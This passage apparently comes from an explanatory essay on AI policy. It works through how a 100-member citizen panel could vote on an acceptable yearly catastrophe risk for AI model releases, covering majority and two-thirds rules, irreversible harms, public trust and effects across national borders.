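### Agreeing on a procedure instead of a risk

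The panel might also fail to agree. Suppose 20 of its 100 members want a limit of 1 in 1,000 per year, 25 want 1 in 10,000, 30 want 1 in 100,000 and 25 want 1 in a million. No limit is the first choice of more than a third of the panel. But if members prefer whichever limit is closer to their own, 1 in 100,000 would win a vote against any of the others. It would beat 1 in 10,000 by 55 to 45, and 1 in a million by 75 to 25.

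Seventy members would still think the limit was wrong, but they could accept it if they had a fair chance to persuade the others, heard the reasons for the result and could try to change it later. This is easier to achieve than agreement on the risk, because nobody has to change their view of how dangerous AI is or how much risk is worth taking. Losing candidates accept elections they think the voters got wrong, and in South Korea more than 90% of the panel said they would respect the result even if it went against them.

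This works less well when a mistake could be permanent. People who lose an election can try again in a few years, but if a release leads to a catastrophe that kills millions, those who wanted a stricter limit can't reverse it. Someone who thinks such a catastrophe is likely has little reason to accept losing by 55 to 45. One remedy is to start from the strictest limit and require a two-thirds majority for any looser one. In the example, the panel would still relax the limit from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000, since 75 members prefer that, but the 45 who want an even looser limit would be too few to get it.

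The wider public also has to trust a procedure that only 100 people took part in, so the panel's evidence and the regulator's reply need to be public. A national panel can speak only for its own country. If Americans decided through a fair procedure to accept a certain risk from American models, Australians could still be attacked by people using those models, despite having no part in the decision.
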